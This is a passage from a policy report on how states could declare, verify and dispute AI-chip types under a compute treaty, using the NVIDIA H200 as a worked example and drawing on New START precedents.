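No agreed procedure exists for declaring, checking or disputing types of chip. The one described here is this report's own illustration, based on existing practices and published research. It would begin with a form. The table shows this form completed for NVIDIA's H200, using the values and the illustrative type test given earlier.

| Field | Entry | Who has the evidence |
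|---|---|---|
| Product, with date of data sheet | H200 SXM | Designer |
| Status | New type: 76% more memory than the H100 | Declaring state |
| Compute dies | One GH100, 814 mm² | Designer and foundry |
| Arithmetic blocks enabled | 132 of 144 | Designer |
| Rates without sparsity | 989.5 teraFLOPS at 16 bits, 1,979 at 8 bits | Designer, or anyone who tests a chip |
| TPP | 15,832 | Calculated from the rates |
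| Memory | 141 GB at 4.8 TB/s | Designer and packaging company |
| Chip-to-chip bandwidth | 900 GB/s | Designer |
| Maximum power | 700 W, configurable | Designer |
| Serial numbers and locations | One line per chip | Owner |

The die entry would refer to a separate list of die designs, as in the two-level declaration described earlier. The form would commit the state to figures that inspectors can check, though it would not prove them by itself. For the H200, it would reveal few technical secrets, because most of the figures are already public. If a state built a chip only for its own data centres, nearly every entry would be new to the other side. Locations would be sensitive in both cases. New START's parties kept identifiers and site coordinates from the public unless they agreed otherwise, and chip owners would want the same protection.

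The closest existing practice is the declaration that American exporters make to their own government under the January 2026 rule.

### Keeping a sealed sample

Next, inspectors could choose 60 packaged chips at random from early production, seal half in a store that opens only when both sides are present, and test the rest. If a dispute arose three years later, experts could compare a current chip with a sealed one.

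The inspectors have to choose the sample themselves, or the owner could hand over its slowest chips. If 5 per cent of the units differed from the declaration, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95^60). A sample of 20 would do so only 64 per cent of the time.

A sealed sample of a chip on open sale would expose very little, since a rival can buy the chip. A sample of a chip that its maker never sells could expose more, because anyone who broke the seal could take the chip apart. No governments are known to have kept sealed reference chips under an arms agreement, but New START had a comparable arrangement for radiation detectors. The inspected side examined them, the parties kept them in tamper-proof containers, and inspectors checked both the containers and the detectors before each use.

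### Looking inside the package

X-ray images of the package should show how many dies and memory stacks it holds, while leaving most of the circuit secret. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) notes that X-rays and CT scans can reveal certain irregularities in a part and its packaging. That may be enough to catch a second die or an extra memory stack, but it wouldn't show whether a die of the same size had new circuits.

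To find that out, a laboratory usually has to remove the package, strip the die layer by layer and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. Software then identifies the wires, transistor gates and connections between layers in the images, and rebuilds the layout. According to *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026), this process can verify a design and detect unauthorised changes, although noise and complicated structures still make the features difficult to identify. *SoK* (2026), a review of two decades of research on hardware reverse engineering, cites a 2024 method for comparing microscope images directly with layout files.

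This is the strongest physical evidence that two dies have the same design, but it exposes the design, is slow and expensive, and destroys the chip. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) therefore proposes combining it with a "cut-and-choose" protocol. In a chip treaty, the maker would present a batch, and the inspectors would choose which chips to destroy and which to trust. The paper also describes X-ray methods that could map a chip's wiring without destroying it, but research on them was still at an early stage.

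A die has so many transistors that inspectors would probably compare only a few agreed regions, such as one arithmetic block, and the maker could hide the rest. But if the maker hid too much, inspectors would have the Avangard problem again, because the hidden regions could contain new circuits.

### Tests that run on the chip

Software tests are much cheaper and leave the chip intact. One kind relies on small differences in how processors round numbers. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) cites findings that these differences identify a GPU's model but not the individual unit. The differences come partly from the software libraries that carry out the calculation, so inspectors would have to use the same software version whenever they compare chips.

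Another kind measures how long each processing block on the chip takes to reach each part of the memory. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) reports trying this on five rented NVIDIA processors. The tests found no division in the memory system of the V100, an older chip. On the H200, the blocks split into two groups of 66, and reading from the other group's side of the memory took 31 extra clock cycles. On the B200, which has two dies, there were two groups of 74, and the same kind of read took 30 extra cycles.

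The three models gave clearly different results, but the test doesn't count dies. The H200 has one compute die and still splits in two, with almost the same delay as the two-die B200. An inspector could therefore recognise a model whose pattern is already recorded, but might misread a new one. Alpay and Alpay measured only one chip of each model. They say the method is not tamper-proof, since whoever controls the machine can refuse to run the test or cut the power.

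A more basic weakness of benchmarks is that they establish only a minimum. A chip that reaches 10,000 TPP in a test may be capable of more if its owner has slowed it down. Inspectors can reduce this risk by testing the reference sample in their own laboratory with their own settings, but a limit built into the chip's firmware would still lower the result. Benchmarking exposes few secrets if the test program is public.

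Identifying an individual chip is a separate task. Someone can move a serial number label to another chip, and someone with the right equipment may be able to extract a digital key stored inside. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying chips by their manufacturing differences instead. A program makes the blocks of a chip race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed forms a fingerprint. The inspector starts the race with an unpredictable number, so the owner can't replay an old answer.

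Tee and Happel tested 24 H200s and matched a single run to the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time. With two runs, they matched every chip. This is promising, but the program already had fingerprints for all 24 chips and picked the closest match. That rule would also assign a match to an undeclared chip, so a treaty would need a cut-off beyond which inspectors reject the match. Tee and Happel want tests on more chips, at different temperatures and after transport. They would record fingerprints before sale, which can't be done for chips already in use.

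### What the foundry could show

The foundry's mask and design records could show whether two products contain the same die, and whether a stepping changed one wire or a whole arithmetic block. No other evidence would be as direct or reveal as much, because a complete set of layout files contains the entire chip design.

A foundry could reveal less by depositing a *hash* of each file, a short code calculated from its contents. If a dispute arose, neutral experts could open the file and confirm from the hash that nobody had altered it since the deposit. But even a trivial correction produces a completely different hash, so comparing two hashes shows only whether the files are identical. The experts would have to read the files to judge how much had changed.

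*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests human inspectors, cameras and inventory audits at chip factories, as well as records of every transfer in the supply chain. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes checking the location and owner of random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, and warns that existing chips would be a challenge. The closest existing practice is foundries' quarterly reporting to the US government, and no foundry is known to have opened its mask records to foreign inspectors.

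### When four countries share one chip

Suppose an American company designs a chip, a Taiwanese foundry makes the die, a Malaysian company packages it, and a Chinese company runs it in Indonesia. None of these companies has all the information the form requires, and inspectors need Indonesia's permission to enter the building where the chip runs.

New START had a rule for a simpler case, the missile test range that Russia leased in Kazakhstan. Russia kept ownership and control of the missiles it tested there and had to report each missile's journey. The missile stayed on the list of the Russian facility it had left, and the range was not a declared facility. That was tolerable for missiles on their way to a test, but chips may stay abroad for as long as they are in use.

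Under a chip treaty, the state where the chips are located could declare them and admit inspectors, the owner's state could count them towards its limit, and the designer's state could certify the type data. If the chips were in a state outside the treaty, the owner's state would have to obtain access for inspectors or keep its companies' chips out of that state. Foundries and packaging companies outside the treaty could supply records under contract, but the treaty could not compel them to.

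In the SS-25 dispute, Moscow had the figures and Washington had to estimate them, but with an H200 in China, an American company knows more about the chip than its Chinese owner does. Washington might be tempted to certify too high a rating, which would use up China's allowance faster. It would have less reason to do so for the H200, because the same rating would apply to every H200 in the United States. That restraint would not exist for a model sold only in China, like the H20, so the owner's state should be able to demand a test.

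### Who has to prove what

A state that wants an exception should have to prove that it qualifies, because it is asking for a lower rating and can get the evidence more easily than its rival can. For example, it should have to prove any claim that a chip's disabled blocks can never be switched on again.

An ordinary declaration should stand until the other side produces some evidence against it, such as a failed benchmark, an unexpected die in an X-ray or a chip whose fingerprint matches no record on file. Otherwise, a rival could challenge every chip and demand design files each time. Once there is evidence, the owner would have to explain the discrepancy and could not simply repeat its claim, as Soviet officials did over the SS-25.

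The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is much harsher on owners. It provides for on-chip mechanisms that would let an Executive Council disable chips remotely if it could not verify compliance. This makes some sense for an agreement meant to prevent dangerous training runs, where waiting for proof might mean acting too late. But disabling chips is out of proportion to a disagreement over whether a chip has a TPP of 10,000 or 11,500. It could also punish an owner for something outside its control, such as a foreign foundry's refusal to release records. In that case the owner should be able to offer other evidence, including any obtained by destroying a few reference chips.

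### Counting the chip in the meantime

A chip treaty could let the owner's declared figure stand during a dispute, as START I did for throw-weight. Suppose a state has 50,000 chips with a declared TPP of 10,000 each, and tests on a sample give 11,500. If the declared figure stands, the state's chips count as 500 million TPP, and another 75 million may go uncounted until the dispute ends.

The opposite rule, using the challenger's figure, would encourage absurd claims. A better interim figure is the one measured on the sample, which raises the total to 575 million. If the state's limit is 550 million, it would have to switch off about 2,200 chips, or 4 per cent of its stock, until the parties settle the dispute. If the state turns out to be right, it can switch them back on, having lost only some computing time. Inspectors would need a way to confirm that the chips were off, for example by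 sealing their power connections.

The dispute also has to end before the product is obsolete. NVIDIA has recently released a new or upgraded data-centre accelerator about once a year. If a commission meets every six months, hears a complaint at one session and gets an answer at the next, the successor may already be on sale. New START had deadlines for some technical matters, but these were also long. A party that received a poor recording of missile test data had 180 days to complain, and the other side had 60 days to respond.

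For chips, a workable timetable might allow 30 days for the owner's explanation, 30 for tests and 30 for a finding by a technical panel. Rival states would probably refuse to let outsiders rule on their compliance. They might accept a panel whose finding set only the interim rating, which would stay in force until both governments agreed to change it. This would give the owner, rather than the other side, a reason to settle the dispute quickly.

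### Updating thresholds without a new treaty

New START let its commission change the treaty's Protocol if the change did not affect substantive rights or obligations. The Protocol contained the 3 per cent threshold for new types, so the parties could perhaps have changed that figure through the commission if both considered the change technical. Parties to a chip treaty often could not change a threshold this way, because the change would affect substantive rights. For example, a higher threshold that let 50,000 chips keep an old rating would change how much computing power a state may have.

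Some of New START's details were easier to update. The minimum size of an object that inspectors could examine depended on the smallest declared missile or bomber, and the parties could revise it when a type entered service or was retired. Each side could also add to its list of inspection aeroplanes, and the change took effect after three months unless the other side objected. A chip treaty could use the same method for new versions of a benchmark or new fields on the form.

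There is also a case for updating thresholds automatically, because a number that suits today's chips may be useless in three years. If the two sides agree on a formula in advance, neither has to consent again just when doing so has become disadvantageous.

However, a formula can go wrong without anyone cheating. Suppose a treaty covers every chip with at least 10 per cent of the TPP of the fastest declared type. With the H100 as the fastest, the threshold is 1,583, and the older A100, at 4,992, is covered. Declaring the B300 would raise the threshold to 5,400 and exempt every A100. Rubin would raise it to 14,000, and any chip with a TPP above about 158,000 would exempt the H100 as well. A state could even build a few very fast chips just to exempt thousands of older ones.

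A formula that could only lower the threshold would avoid this, but it might gradually extend the treaty to gaming cards and laptops. Governments can also legitimately object to any automatic change in what they may own, because their legislatures approved particular limits and their companies bought chips relying on those limits.

The better arguments are for automatically updating tests, data fields and ratings for newly declared chips, and against doing so for limits on what a state may hold. Changes to thresholds fall in between. They could take effect after three months unless a party objected, but a state that benefits from the old threshold could then object every time. To discourage this, the treaty could count the chip that prompted the change at its measured performance while the objection lasted.
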